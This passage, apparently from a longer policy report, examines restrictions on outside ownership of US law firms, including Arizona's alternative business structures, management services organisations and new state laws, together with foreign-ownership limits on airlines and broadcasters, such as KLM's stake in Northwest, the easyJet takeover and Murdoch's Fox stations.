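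In 2009 the ABA set up another review, the Commission on Ethics 20/20. The commission ruled out stock-market listings, passive outside investment and multidisciplinary practices. It considered letting non-lawyers who worked in a firm hold a minority stake, but set that idea aside in 2012. Opponents of non-lawyer ownership then asked the delegates to reaffirm the policy of 2000. According to the ABA Journal's *ABA House Postpones Resolution Reaffirming Opposition to Nonlawyer Ownership of Law Firms*, 92 people asked to speak, four did, and the delegates postponed the resolution indefinitely, which left the old policy in place.

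In 2020 the ABA encouraged states to try regulatory innovations that might make legal help more affordable. A last-minute amendment added a statement that nothing in the resolution should be read as altering Rule 5.4. LawNext's *Mixed Messages from the ABA as It Reaffirms Rule Against Nonlawyer Ownership* (2022) reports that, according to an insider, the amendment was meant to "defang" the resolution. Delegates unanimously reaffirmed Rule 5.4's ownership ban in 2022, but only after an amendment that also reaffirmed the 2020 policy, so the vote probably overstates how far they agreed.

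The law firm Jacoby & Meyers wanted outside investors and sued, arguing that New York's ban on non-lawyer ownership violated its constitutional rights to associate with others and to petition the courts. The Second Circuit rejected the claim in *Jacoby & Meyers v. The Presiding Justices* (2017), after at least five years of litigation. The judges held that a for-profit law firm did not have the rights it claimed. They added that even if it did, the state had adequate reasons for the rule, and the rule had too little effect on the relationship between lawyers and clients to be an unlawful burden.

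### Washington, D.C., Utah and Arizona

Washington, D.C. has long allowed some non-lawyer partners. The firm must provide only legal services, and the non-lawyer must do professional work that helps provide them. The rule, published by the D.C. Bar, also requires the firm to put the conditions in writing and makes its lawyers as responsible for non-lawyer partners as they would be for lawyers. Under this rule, a competition-law firm could make an economist a partner but could not sell a stake to an investment fund.

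Utah and Arizona went much further in August 2020 because many people could not afford a lawyer. Utah's supreme court created a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can get waivers from the ownership ban, the separate ban on non-lawyers practising law, or both. Arizona's supreme court abolished its ownership ban because it had decided the ban was an economic restriction and not an ethical rule, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). Since January 2021 the court has licensed firms with non-lawyer owners as alternative business structures (ABSs).

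Utah's programme has since shrunk, while Arizona's has grown. Utah had 39 participants in 2022 but only 11 at the end of April 2025, because regulators had narrowed the criteria. Its sandbox is due to expire in 2027. Arizona had 19 ABSs in 2022 and 136 in April 2025. Arizona's *ABS Committee Annual Report to Supreme Court for 2024* (2025) states that the court granted 51 licences in 2024 and refused none. The Washington Times (2026) reported more than 150 approvals by April 2026.

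The owners include some of the outsiders that the ABA had tried to exclude. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, won a licence in early 2025. The court required that KPMG's law firm not serve KPMG's audit clients, according to *KPMG Launches U.S. Law Firm After Landing Arizona Approval* (Campisi, 2025). Later that year, Bloomberg Law's *Tracking the Highs and Lows in ABS World* (2025) listed a subsidiary of the fund manager Franklin Templeton among the new entrants.

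Many of these owners were not mainly interested in Arizona. Reporters at the *Arizona Republic* found that at least half of the licensees did business in other states and only a tenth emphasised Arizona in their marketing. Some worked largely as call centres that signed up clients across the country and passed their cases to other lawyers. One licensed firm belonged to a reality-television star with no connection to the state, according to LawNext's *Arizona Republic Investigation Finds Consumer Harm, Loopholes and Conflicts of Interest* (2026).

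In March 2026 the policy-making body for Arizona's courts tightened the rules. An ABS must now provide legal services itself, not just make referrals, and do at least part of its business for people in Arizona, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026). KPMG had lobbied against narrower limits, and its lawyers told court officials that they would undermine innovation (Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Opposes Proposed Limits on Its Legal Work Outside Arizona* (2026)). A national business can probably meet the Arizona business requirement with a few local clients.

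### Complaints and quality after the reforms

The best-known study of the two programmes is *Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues, 2022), from Stanford Law School. It examines what kinds of business the reforms would produce and whom those businesses would serve. It draws on the applications and other public documents of all 57 businesses that Utah and Arizona had authorised by June 2022, and on interviews with 37 providers, about half of them in England and Wales.

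Of the 57 businesses, 48 served consumers or small firms. Non-lawyers had a stake or some other partnership in 51, and held at least half the ownership in 37. Some were established companies adding lawyers to an existing service, such as LegalZoom, which helps customers fill in legal documents and wanted to employ lawyers to advise them as well. But the only businesses set up mainly to serve people on low incomes were non-profits in Utah, where the waivers also let trained non-lawyers give legal advice. This suggests outside ownership alone did little for the poorest clients.

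Engstrom and Ricca's team found few complaints. Arizona reported none, and Utah reported eleven, or one for every 2,123 services. Six of Utah's complaints concerned possible harm from the legal service. For comparison, the researchers used an ABA survey's figure of about one complaint for every 15 lawyers and estimated that a lawyer provides 215 services a year. They concluded that lawyers receive about one complaint per 2,150 services, almost the same rate as in Utah.

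However, 15 times 215 is 3,225. If both inputs are right, Utah's businesses received about 50% more complaints per service than ordinary lawyers did. One input may be a misprint, so the conclusion could still be correct. The comparison is weak either way, because the estimate of 215 services comes from legal aid statistics, and most lawyers do other kinds of work. Ricca had also been the founding director of the Utah office that regulates the sandbox and still sat on its executive committee.

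*Legal Innovation After Reform* (Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca, 2025) updated the study and again found minimal harm. Utah had recorded only 20 complaints by April 2025. Two ABSs in Arizona had faced formal discipline, both over procedure and oversight.

The *Arizona Republic* reached a much less favourable conclusion in early 2026. Its reporters interviewed clients and read court records, and found that clients or authorities had accused more than a dozen licensees of harming clients or breaking consumer-protection law. Prosecutors in Alabama were investigating one firm's links to what they called a deceptive scheme involving car-accident victims. The reporters also found that several members of the committee that advises the court on licences earned money advising applicants.

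The two sets of findings are compatible. The Stanford researchers relied on complaints and disciplinary orders that regulators had published, which may miss harm to clients who don't know where to complain. A client in Alabama, for example, may not know that a court in Arizona licensed the firm. The reporters went looking for bad cases, so their work can't show how common such cases are. Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, responded that she had yet to see any data on whether ABSs harm clients at a higher rate than other law firms. Judging the ownership ban requires that comparison, and neither investigation made it.

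The dispute also bears on whether conduct rules can replace an ownership restriction. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, defended the programme but said it was unrealistic to expect the court to monitor licensees all the time: "We don't have the capacity to do that." Congress had a similar doubt about bank examiners in 1956 and chose to restrict ownership.

### How a management services organisation works

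Investors can profit from a law firm without an Arizona licence by using a management services organisation (MSO). They own the business that supports the legal practice, while lawyers own the practice itself. Investors had already used MSOs to enter medicine, where many states have similar rules.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a firm that adopts this structure splits into two companies. One remains a law firm, owned entirely by its lawyers, which practises law and receives the legal fees. The other, the MSO, takes over nearly all of the non-legal business, which might include the offices, software, billing and marketing. Anyone can own the MSO. Investors might buy shares from the law firm's partners, who would then receive a lump sum, or put new money into the MSO to help the business grow.

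The law firm then pays the MSO for its services. Suppose a firm collects $50 million a year in legal fees and spends $20 million on non-legal operations. It transfers these operations to an MSO, sells 60% of the MSO to investors, and agrees to pay it a fixed $25 million a year. The MSO makes a profit of $5 million, so the investors earn $3 million from a legal practice without owning any of the law firm.

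The contract could instead set the MSO's payment at half of the firm's legal fees. The payment would still be $25 million in the first year, but the two contracts would require different payments as soon as the firm's income changed.

| Law firm's legal fees | MSO's profit with a fixed payment of $25 million | MSO's profit with a payment of half the legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $5 million | $0 |
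| $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $60 million | $5 million | $10 million |

Under the percentage contract, the investors earn more whenever the lawyers bring in more fees, and the arrangement is fee sharing under Rule 5.4. The fixed payment is easier to defend because it pays for services at a price agreed in advance. But the parties could reset the "fixed" payment every year to half of the previous year's legal fees. The investors would then receive much the same income as under the percentage contract, but a year later. A payment far above what the services are worth would raise a similar problem.

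An MSO can also break the rule by taking control of legal work, for example by deciding which settlements the lawyers should accept. Less direct influence is harder to classify. If the MSO owns the firm's software and employs its support staff, the lawyers may be reluctant to refuse its requests because leaving could be very expensive. An official would need to examine who actually had control.

Rich and Brahin (2026), in *HB 5487 Passes, Ushering in New Regulation of MSOs, ABS Models*, defend the structure. They argue that an MSO is like any other vendor if it acts as a conventional supplier, leaves legal decisions to lawyers, and takes no payment tied to fees or profits. Rich advises on MSO deals, but this is a fair description of the cautious version, since law firms have long rented offices and bought software from companies that lawyers don't own.

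There appears to be no published estimate of how many law firms used MSOs in 2026 or how much legal work those firms did. MSOs don't need a court's licence, unlike Arizona ABSs, and their contracts are usually private. The law firm Dykema writes in *Illinois Takes Aim at Legal MSOs* that many people saw MSOs as a way to attract investment while keeping lawyers independent. The clearest sign of MSOs' growth is that two state legislatures restricted them in the summer of 2026.

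### New restrictions in 2025 and 2026

California acted first, restricting ABSs through Assembly Bill 931. The law, signed in October 2025, generally forbids California lawyers to share legal fees with an ABS from another state. *Business and Professions Code section 6156* sets damages at $10,000 per violation or three times the consumer's losses, whichever is greater. The section exempts contracts that set a specific dollar price, as long as no payment depends on a referral or on the amount a client recovers. KPMG could therefore still work with California lawyers for a set price, but an Arizona personal-injury firm could not take a percentage of a Californian's settlement.

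This exemption matches the interests of the bill's backers. The California Legislature's analysis names Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, as the source of the bill. These lawyers compete with Arizona's personal-injury firms for clients. Engstrom said the law's narrow scope "reflects the politics of the issue" and the power of plaintiffs' lawyers in California (*California Law Banning Contingency Fee Sharing With ABS Firms*, 2025). Brahin, Porte and Rich expected the law to largely freeze ABS experiments in the state for four years (*Regulatory Retrenchment in California*, 2025). A court dismissed an early constitutional challenge, according to the National Law Review's *New California Law Prohibits Fee Sharing with Alternative Business Structures* (2026).

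The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Legal Practice Integrity and Fee-Sharing Prohibition Act* is broader. It bars lawyers from sharing fees with any alternative business structure. Lawyers may pay a management services organization a flat or hourly fee, but not a percentage of legal fees, revenues or profits, or an amount that depends on the results of cases. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the governor signed the act on 4 June and that it would take effect on 12 August.

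The act also lets clients and competing law firms enforce the restriction. A client can sue to recover the fees paid to a law firm that breaks it. A competitor that has lost revenue or may lose it can also sue, after notifying the state's attorney general and waiting 60 days. The competitor can get a court order and its legal costs, while the improper payments go to the state. Competitors have a stronger reason to investigate than disciplinary authorities, which may be slow to look into a complicated investment deal when no client has complained.

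Colorado's law firms can still raise outside money. The act permits loans secured on future fees, an arrangement that APRL said gives lenders more power than shareholders have. It also lets funders pay for a specific case if their return is interest or a multiple of their investment rather than a share of the fees.

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2026) made the act a priority in an unusual partnership with the Colorado Trial Lawyers Association, whose members often sue businesses. Companies have their own reason to oppose outside investment, because it could pay for more lawsuits against them. The US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform makes this argument for Rule 5.4, warning that investors in litigation want more control over civil cases and more profit from them.

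Illinois enacted its own restrictions on 7 August 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) described Illinois as the second state to legislate against outside investors' influence on how law firms operate. The law bars MSOs and other companies not owned by lawyers from interfering with lawyers' professional judgment or hiring decisions, and from charging fees based "directly or indirectly" on a firm's revenue, fees or profits. The word "indirectly" could cover a fixed payment that the parties reset each year to follow revenue, but Rich and Brahin complain that the law doesn't define the word and could also affect ordinary suppliers.

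They also point out that the law exempts firms with more than $300 million in annual revenue. This exemption is hard to justify by a concern for independence, since investors could influence lawyers at a large firm too. Their other objection is that the legislature had no constitutional authority to pass these restrictions, because only the Illinois Supreme Court may regulate the practice of law. If the courts agree, the limits specific to MSOs would fall, but the state's version of Rule 5.4 would remain in force.

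The new laws add to the older rule, and some are temporary. California's expires on 1 January 2030 and Colorado's on 1 September 2029, unless legislators vote to extend them. Florida, Maryland and Texas have also restricted lawyers from working with alternative business structures (ABSs) in other states, but Washington's supreme court has approved a pilot of non-lawyer ownership.

As of August 2026, the ban on non-lawyers owning law firms had held in nearly every state, and only Arizona had abolished it. It is less clear whether the ban still kept investors from profiting from legal work, because Arizona's few licensees operate nationally and the amount of business that has moved to management services organizations (MSOs) is unknown. If a large share of firms turned out to be paying investors through MSOs, it would be more accurate to say the ban had been bypassed.

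### England, Australia and Germany

England and Wales removed a similar restriction through the Legal Services Act 2007, mainly to increase competition. Paton describes the Act as the direct result of government involvement and says it effectively ended the legal profession's self-regulation. A non-lawyer who wants more than 10% of an alternative business structure (ABS), or significant influence over it, needs special approval. Each ABS must also have one officer responsible for legal compliance and another for financial compliance.

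The first ABS received its licence in 2012, and by 2022 there were more than 1,600, about 10% of the regulated market. Large corporations did not take over. Most ABSs were existing law firms that had changed their structure, and 85% of solicitors' firms still had four partners or fewer. Engstrom and Ricca's team found little or no difference between ABSs and other firms in data from the main regulator and the complaints ombudsman. But the reform did less than its supporters had hoped. A 2020 study found it had only a limited effect on competition.

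The English record is longer than Arizona's, and it weakens the claim that outside ownership must damage legal services. It is less useful for predicting what would happen in the United States, because English regulation was very different before the reform.

Australia started earlier, with New South Wales allowing limited multidisciplinary practices in 1994. From 2001, the state let lawyers share revenue with non-lawyers in incorporated firms. The Australian firm Slater & Gordon later became the first law firm in the world to sell shares on a stock exchange. Like the Kutak Commission, Australian regulators relied on conduct rules, setting objectives for how a firm should manage itself, such as competent work and prompt communication with clients.

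Germany kept its restriction, which allowed lawyers and members of certain other professions to own a law firm but barred purely financial investors. In 2021 an Austrian company bought 51% of a small German firm called Halmer, and the Munich bar withdrew the firm's licence. Halmer argued that the ban violated the free movement of capital within the European Union. On 19 December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the firm in case C-295/23. The judges accepted that a country could reasonably doubt whether lawyers would stay independent in a firm partly owned by people interested only in profit.

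Halmer and Jacoby & Meyers both lost because judges accepted lawyers' independence as a sufficient reason for the ban, without proof that investors had harmed clients. Neither ruling requires a government to keep such a restriction. The German parliament could still repeal its ban, as the British parliament did, if it came to care more about competition.

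## Foreign-ownership limits on airlines

Airline law excludes investors because of their nationality, whereas the rules on banks and law firms exclude them because of their other business or profession. An American investment fund can buy an entire American airline, but a foreign airline with decades of experience cannot buy a third of the votes in one.

Only a "citizen of the United States" can obtain the certificate that a US airline needs. The Department of Transportation considers a company a citizen only if US citizens hold at least 75% of the votes and have actual control. The president and at least two-thirds of the directors and other managing officers must also be citizens. The department counts an American director as foreign if foreign investors chose that director, or if financial ties to those investors make independence unlikely.

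Congress wrote the first version of the limit in 1926, when it required US citizens to own at least 51% of any aircraft on the US register. In 1938 it applied the requirement to the airline itself and set the threshold at 75% of the votes. The threshold was still 75% when GAO reviewed the law in *Issues Relating to Foreign Investment and Control of U.S. Airlines* (2003).

*Airline Competition* (GAO, 1992) lists four reasons that industry analysts gave for the restriction. First, the early airlines depended on government mail contracts, and Congress didn't want the subsidy to go abroad. Second, Congress was wary of foreign aircraft over American territory. Third, the armed forces relied on civilian planes in emergencies. Fourth, international routes depended on agreements between governments. The first two reasons had mostly lapsed by 1992, because the one remaining direct subsidy supplied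 only 0.05% of the industry's revenue and foreign airlines already flew to many inland cities.

The military reason was still serious. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet programme, airlines promise aircraft and crews for emergencies in return for access to peacetime military business. These airlines carried 63% of the passengers flown to the Persian Gulf during the 1990–91 war. Defence officials feared that a foreign owner might pull an airline out of the programme. But they told GAO in 2019 that foreign investors could probably hold 49% of the votes without causing unmanageable problems, as long as they didn't gain control. The military argument therefore supports the control requirement much better than it supports the 25% limit.

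### KLM's investment in Northwest

The best-documented example of how officials judge control began in 1989, when a company called Wings bought Northwest Airlines, largely with borrowed money. The Dutch airline KLM supplied about 57% of Wings's equity, mostly in exchange for non-voting shares. KLM held about 5% of the votes and other foreigners held about 15%, so the deal was within the 25% limit. KLM was also to appoint one of the twelve directors and a three-person committee that would advise Wings on managing Northwest.

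The department objected anyway. In a settlement that September, Northwest and Wings agreed to reduce KLM's investment and, in the meantime, to place KLM's stake above 25% of the total equity in a trust under an American trustee. They also gave up the advisory committee, and KLM's director had to stay out of decisions about competition and international aviation.

Northwest never had to complete the reduction. U.S. airlines lost heavily in 1990, and officials worried that a forced sale would damage the company. They extended the deadline twice, and in January 1991 they let KLM keep its investment, with only the part above 49% of total equity held in the trust. They allowed KLM more directors, citing a "liberalized aviation relationship" with the Netherlands. But KLM's directors still had to stay out of the same decisions, and the department warned that a foreign chairman would be grounds for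 a new review, according to GAO.

The statute hadn't changed between the two decisions, but officials had roughly doubled the amount of foreign equity they would accept. The Secretary of Transportation announced 49% as general policy in the same month as the second decision. Officials were much less flexible about foreign control. KLM provided most of the equity in the buyout but had no say in how Northwest competed with other airlines, including KLM.

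An airline can also fail the control test because of the terms of its financing. In 1990 the department cancelled the temporary licence of Discovery Airlines, a small start-up, after finding that its American managers could not act independently of foreign interests. One reason was that unusual terms in its aircraft leases gave British Aerospace power over its operations. Bar rules generally let a law firm accept a loan on terms that give the lender great influence, so the airline restriction prevents a workaround that the law-firm restriction allows.

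Its weakness is that investors don't have to wait for the department's approval. KLM's investment was final before officials had fully analysed it. GAO warned in 1992 that late reviews could create pressure to approve marginal deals, because a completed investment is hard to undo. Northwest's extensions are consistent with that warning.

The department also relies on airlines to report changes in ownership and on others to complain. Competitors have good reason to complain. In May 2002 officials told the cargo airline DHL Airways that it still qualified as American despite the involvement of Deutsche Post, the German postal company. Federal Express and United Parcel Service petitioned for a public review, and in April 2003 Congress ordered the department to bring in an administrative law judge.

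### Nationality clauses in air agreements

An airline needs a foreign government's permission to fly to that country. The United States wanted an open system when it hosted an international aviation conference in 1944, but other countries preferred to negotiate routes, fares and capacity in pairs. Each agreement covers the airlines of the two countries that signed it, and a nationality clause lets either country refuse an airline from the other if that country's citizens don't own and control it. Without the clause, an airline from a third country could gain access by buying an airline the agreement covers, while its own government offered nothing in return.

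Suppose country A repeals its ownership limit. Its main airline earns $100 million a year in profit: $40 million at home, $35 million on routes to country B, and $25 million on routes to country C. An investor from country D buys the airline and can raise profit by 20% on every route it keeps. B and C must each decide whether to keep admitting the airline.

| Governments that admit the airline | Profit on remaining routes before improvements | Profit after a 20% improvement |
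|---|---|---|
| B and C | $100 million | $120 million |
| B only | $75 million | $90 million |
| C only | $65 million | $78 million |
| Neither | $40 million | $48 million |

The purchase pays off only if both governments agree. If either refuses, the airline earns less than before, even though its new owner runs it better. The real loss could be larger, because fewer international passengers would connect to its domestic flights. Country A can quickly repeal its own limit, but it would have to renegotiate with B and C to protect the airline's routes.

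B and C might still agree, since the clause allows them to refuse but doesn't oblige them to, and they may want something from A. The clause also gives the United States little reason to reject a 49% limit, since American citizens would still hold most of the votes. The 2006 dispute was about control. Continental and the Air Line Pilots Association argued that airlines could lose foreign routes if foreign investors managed much of their business. The Department of Transportation replied that citizens would retain both "substantial ownership and effective control", as the agreements required, but the other governments would also have had to accept that interpretation.

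Governments can also use ownership limits to bargain for concessions. In 1992 British Airways offered to invest $750 million in USAir for about 44% of the equity and 21% of the votes, along with significant influence over major investment and financing decisions. It withdrew the offer before the Department of Transportation had ruled, partly because of changes that negotiators were seeking in the US-UK aviation agreement. It later invested $300 million without that influence, according to GAO. If a government can trade foreign investment for routes, it has a reason to keep its limit until it gets something for raising it.

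### Failed reforms, 1991 to 2018

The reform proposals of 1991 and 2003 both followed heavy airline losses. In May 2003 the Bush administration asked Congress to let foreigners hold up to 49% of an airline's votes while leaving control with citizens. It argued that airlines needed more sources of capital to cope with shocks such as the Iraq war and the SARS outbreak. Most major airlines wanted better access to foreign money, and their trade association supported the plan. Labour groups opposed it, citing national security and workers' welfare.

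After an attempt to loosen the restriction, Congress kept the limit at 25% and made the law stricter by writing the requirement of actual control into the statute. Officials were already enforcing that requirement, so little changed in practice, but they could no longer drop it on their own authority.

But the statute didn't define "actual control", and in November 2005 the department proposed a narrower interpretation. An airline's shareholders or directors could have let foreign investors decide its routes, fleet and branding, but U.S. citizens would have had to control its founding documents, safety, security and commitments to military airlift. The change would have applied mainly to investors from countries that had open-skies agreements with the United States and gave American investors similar opportunities.

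More than 100 members of Congress criticised the plan during the first comment period, according to AviationPros' *Foreign Control of Skies Debated*. Unions expected fewer and worse jobs. In May 2006 the department revised the plan to let the American side revoke any delegated authority at any time, so that citizens would keep actual control. It told the unions that American shareholders would use this power if a foreign airline tried to move long-haul flights to its own planes at their expense.

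The revision weakened the plan's appeal to investors. Delta, which supported the reform, called the new condition "flatly inconsistent" with the aim of attracting foreign investment. British Airways and Virgin Atlantic, which might have been expected to support the plan, opposed it and wanted clearer guidance on what it would allow. The revision may have won over US Airways, which had opposed the original plan but appears among the supporters in the Department of Transportation's final notice.

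Both houses of Congress voted in 2006 to stop the plan, and Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey introduced the Senate measure, according to Fox News' *Bush Administration Withdraws Plan for More Foreign Control of U.S. Airlines*. The department withdrew the plan that December but still called its own way of judging control "obsolete". The withdrawal frustrated the European Union, which was negotiating an air agreement with the United States. Business Travel News reported that Jacques Barrot, a vice-president of the European Commission, had considered the plan "an essential element" of that agreement.

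The agency in charge of the restriction wanted to weaken it, but Congress blocked the change. In the dispute over Wal-Mart's bank a few months later, the FDIC delayed applications from commercial companies while Congress failed to pass a ban. Either an agency or a legislature can therefore protect a restriction when the other won't.

A 2018 House bill would have raised the limit on foreign voting ownership to 49% and reduced the required share of citizens on the board from 67% to 51%. It didn't get past committee, and nobody had reintroduced it by June 2019.

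### Alliances instead of ownership

KLM eventually found a way to work with Northwest without relying on its ownership stake. In November 1992 the U.S. Department of Transportation ruled that Northwest was still under American control, although the alliance necessarily gave KLM influence over Northwest's commercial decisions. The next year, the two airlines formed the first international code-sharing alliance with antitrust immunity. Code sharing means that an airline sells tickets under its own name for flights that a partner operates. In 1997 KLM decided to sell its stake and concentrate on the alliance.

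Competing airlines would normally break antitrust law by agreeing on fares. The department can grant alliance partners immunity from that law, which lets them coordinate fares, schedules and the growth of their shared network. If each partner has a morning flight across the Atlantic, for example, they can move one to the evening and set both fares together, much as a single owner would. In the closest partnerships, called joint ventures, the airlines also share revenue on the routes the venture covers. American, Delta and United all had antitrust immunity with their main alliance partners by 2019.

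The Department of Transportation enforces the ownership restriction and also approves alliances, the main way airlines get around it. These roles are consistent if the restriction is meant to keep American airlines under American management, since each alliance partner remains a separate company and can leave. But alliances defeat much of the restriction's purpose if it is meant to keep foreign airlines from influencing American ones.

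Alliances are still a limited substitute for ownership. A foreign partner can't replace the American airline's managers and has no claim on the profits from domestic flights. Alliances can also fail. USAir complained in court filings in 1996 that its alliance with British Airways had never worked as the two had hoped, and the alliance ended the following year. United argued in 2006 that American airlines needed to expand their own networks and couldn't rely on their partners alone.

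Some airlines have combined alliances with small shareholdings. In 1989 Delta, Swissair and Singapore Airlines formed a partnership in which each held up to 5% of the votes in the other two. Lufthansa once had a stake in JetBlue. These stakes may strengthen a partnership, but they are far too small to replace a merger.

### Did foreign investors still want to get in?

For its 2019 report, GAO asked 20 organisations, including airlines, unions, consumer groups and investment banks, what would happen if foreigners could hold 49% of an American airline's votes but citizens still had to control it. The organisations generally expected little effect on competition or jobs. The large American airlines didn't need the money, the large foreign airlines already belonged to alliances, and new airlines would struggle to get space at busy airports whoever funded them. Department officials and one bank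 analyst said that foreigners generally held no more than 15% of any American airline, which was below the existing limit.

A few organisations disagreed. Representatives of a consumer group and a travel industry group thought a higher limit might attract some investors, and the travel group mentioned foreign airlines outside the main alliances. A cargo airline hoped that an American reform would persuade other countries to relax their limits so that it could buy airlines abroad.

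Pressure on the 25% limit was weak in 2019 but had been much stronger when airlines were losing money. In 1992, officials at two major airlines and a start-up told GAO that foreign investors had offered them more money than the law let them accept. Six large American airlines had gone bankrupt since January 1991. GAO also found "keen interest" in new sources of capital in 2003.

The 2019 interviews covered only a modest reform, which would have allowed larger foreign stakes without control. Such a stake offers little to an investor who wants to run an airline, and two industry associations said that foreign interest could increase if investors were allowed to take control. Some likely buyers were not represented, because four foreign airlines and a private equity firm declined to discuss the subject or did not respond. GAO cautioned that its 20 interviews could not be generalised.

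Polar Air Cargo was the only airline near the limit in 2019. The German-owned DHL Express held 49% of its equity, the most the department's guidance allowed, and 25% of its votes, the most the statute allowed. This suggests that the limits constrained investors with a strong commercial reason to buy. Alliances probably reduced the pressure from foreign passenger airlines, which could get many of the benefits of ownership without challenging the law.

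By June 2019 the restriction had lasted 81 years in its 1938 form, and companies still had to pass the citizenship test to operate as US airlines. Congress doesn't appear to have repealed the restriction since. International flights are a partial exception, because foreign partners can help set an American airline's fares and schedules without owning any of it.

### Looser limits abroad and the easyJet takeover

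In 2018, Canada allowed foreigners to hold up to 49% of the votes in its airlines. The change addressed the limited supply of capital at home, a problem that American airlines mostly didn't have. One start-up told GAO that an American private equity firm was a key source of its money. Even so, Canada went no further than the reform that Congress had rejected in 2003.

Chile, Costa Rica and El Salvador replaced numerical limits on foreign ownership with a requirement that an airline have its principal place of business in the country. Chile pursued more liberal air-service rules to improve its connections abroad. A World Economic Forum report found that these changes had helped make cross-border mergers possible, including one between a Chilean and a Brazilian airline. It also found that most countries had changed their ownership laws only slightly or not at all.

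Since creating a single aviation market in the 1990s, the European Union has let citizens of any member country own all of an airline in any other. Member countries and their citizens must still own more than 50% of each airline and effectively control it. The reform helped low-cost airlines expand across Europe. It also avoided the problem in the example of countries A, B and C, at least for flights within the EU, because the members jointly opened their markets to one another.

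In 2026 two American investment firms competed to buy easyJet, a British airline that needs to meet the EU's ownership test to keep flying routes inside the EU. Castlelake had already agreed a deal at £6.90 a share when Apollo offered £7.15. Then, on 22 July, Reuters reported that the EU planned to begin revising its airline ownership rules that autumn. EasyJet's shares fell by as much as 12% before partly recovering, according to *EU will Beteiligungsregeln für Airlinesektor straffen* (2026), an article on the German aviation site aero.de.

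The EU was concerned that an American firm could bring in a European partner to satisfy the majority-ownership rule while making the important decisions itself. The rule already requires effective European control, so the revision was meant to make that requirement harder to evade. The fall in the share price suggests that investors thought stricter enforcement could stop a sale.

Apollo agreed in August to buy easyJet for about £5.7 billion, and Castlelake withdrew (Law360, *EasyJet Agrees To $7.7B Apollo Buyout, Castlelake Bows Out*). Regulators did not approve the deal immediately, and easyJet moved its shareholder vote to November (aero.de, *Apollo trifft bei Easyjet-Übernahme auf Gegenwind*, 2026). In October Apollo changed the planned board to ease the EU's concerns (ch-aviation, *Apollo reshapes easyJet takeover board to ease EU concerns*). The changes resemble the limits on KLM's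 directors at Northwest, although Apollo wanted to buy the whole company.

EasyJet's shareholders overwhelmingly approved its sale to Apollo on 11 November (Cross, 2026, *Shareholders approve easyJet's £5.7bn Apollo takeover*). Three days later, *EasyJet vers Apollo, mais l'Europe peut faire dérailler le rachat* (Montor, 2026) described the EU's ownership and control test as the decisive remaining obstacle. It was unclear whether the Commission had formally proposed its stricter rules by then, but Apollo already had to show that Europeans would own most of the airline and effectively control it. EasyJet hoped to complete the sale by the end of March 2027.

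## Foreign-ownership limits on broadcasters

No official can let foreign investors hold more than 25% of the votes in an American airline. Broadcasting law uses the same figure, but as the point at which a company needs permission.

Section 310(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 bars foreign citizens and foreign companies from holding a broadcast licence. It also bars a company from holding one if foreigners own or vote more than 20% of its stock. American parent companies own most licence holders. When foreigners own or vote more than 25% of a parent's stock, the section lets the FCC refuse or revoke the licence if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest.

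The FCC has excused some telephone carriers from the 20% limit, but it has no power to do so for broadcasters, as a draft of its *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026) explains. Even so, a broadcaster can often choose which limit applies. For example, a foreign fund that wants 40% of a company with a television licence cannot legally buy the shares directly. But if the company first sets up an American parent, the fund can buy 40% of the parent with the FCC's approval. The 20% limit therefore affects how companies arrange a deal more than how much foreigners can invest.

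The 25% clause, read literally, allows a larger stake unless the FCC finds a reason to refuse it. Yet the FCC traditionally treated 25% as the "presumptive limit" for broadcasters, and the 2026 draft describes the clause as prohibiting larger stakes unless the FCC finds them in the public interest. This reverses the default that Congress wrote. Because the agency had for decades applied the rule more strictly than its text required, it could later relax the rule without asking Congress.

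### Fears of propaganda

The Radio Act of 1912 reserved licences for American citizens and companies. The Radio Act of 1927 added a one-fifth limit on foreign votes, and the 1934 Act added the clause on parent companies. The FCC traces these restrictions to wartime concerns about protecting government messages and communications with ships, and about keeping foreign propaganda off the air. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Letter to FCC on Paramount* (2026), in which Democratic senators objected to a merger, attributes them to fears of espionage and propaganda during the First World War. That explanation fits the 1927 and 1934 laws better than the 1912 law, which came before the war.

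The worry about propaganda also explains why the FCC was more lenient about foreign ownership of telephone companies. The FCC had "heightened concern" about foreign influence over broadcasters because they decide what to transmit, whereas telephone companies carry other people's messages.

### Rupert Murdoch and Fox

In 1985 the Australian publisher Rupert Murdoch and a partner agreed to buy seven television stations from Metromedia for more than $2 billion. The sale depended on Murdoch becoming an American citizen, which he did. The stations became the core of the Fox network.

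Murdoch's shares carried 76% of the votes in the company that owned the stations. News Corporation, his company in Sydney, held the other 24%, just below the benchmark. But it also held about 99% of the equity, according to *The Little Network That Could*, a 1995 law review article. The controlling owner was now a US citizen, but the money still came from Australia.

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) challenged Fox in 1993. It argued that Fox had hidden its ownership structure from the FCC, and that minority buyers, who already struggled to outbid American investors, would find it even harder to outbid foreign ones. NBC also filed a petition, in November 1994. Fox had been trying to buy stations affiliated with the older networks, including NBC's, and accused NBC of using the FCC to block competition.

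Fox argued that the benchmark covered only stock that foreigners owned directly and "of record", not money they contributed indirectly (Taylor, in *Witch-Hunt or Whitewash?*). FCC staff disagreed and proposed making News Corporation cut its equity from 99% to 25% (Los Angeles Times, *FCC Likely to Delay Vote on Fox Proposal*, 1995).

The commissioners found in May 1995 that Fox had exceeded the benchmark, but asked for further comments on whether to allow it. James Quello, the only one who had joined the unanimous 1985 vote for Fox, thought they already had enough evidence to grant a waiver (Quello (1995), in *Fox Television Stations, Inc. Renewal of License of Station WNYW-TV*). They let Murdoch keep the stations that July (The Christian Science Monitor, *FCC to Let Murdoch Keep Fox TV Stations*). Quello explained that Fox had relied in good faith on the FCC's "rather fluid" precedents,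 that a forced change would be unfair to its investors, and that an American citizen controlled both companies. He also credited Fox with encouraging new television networks.

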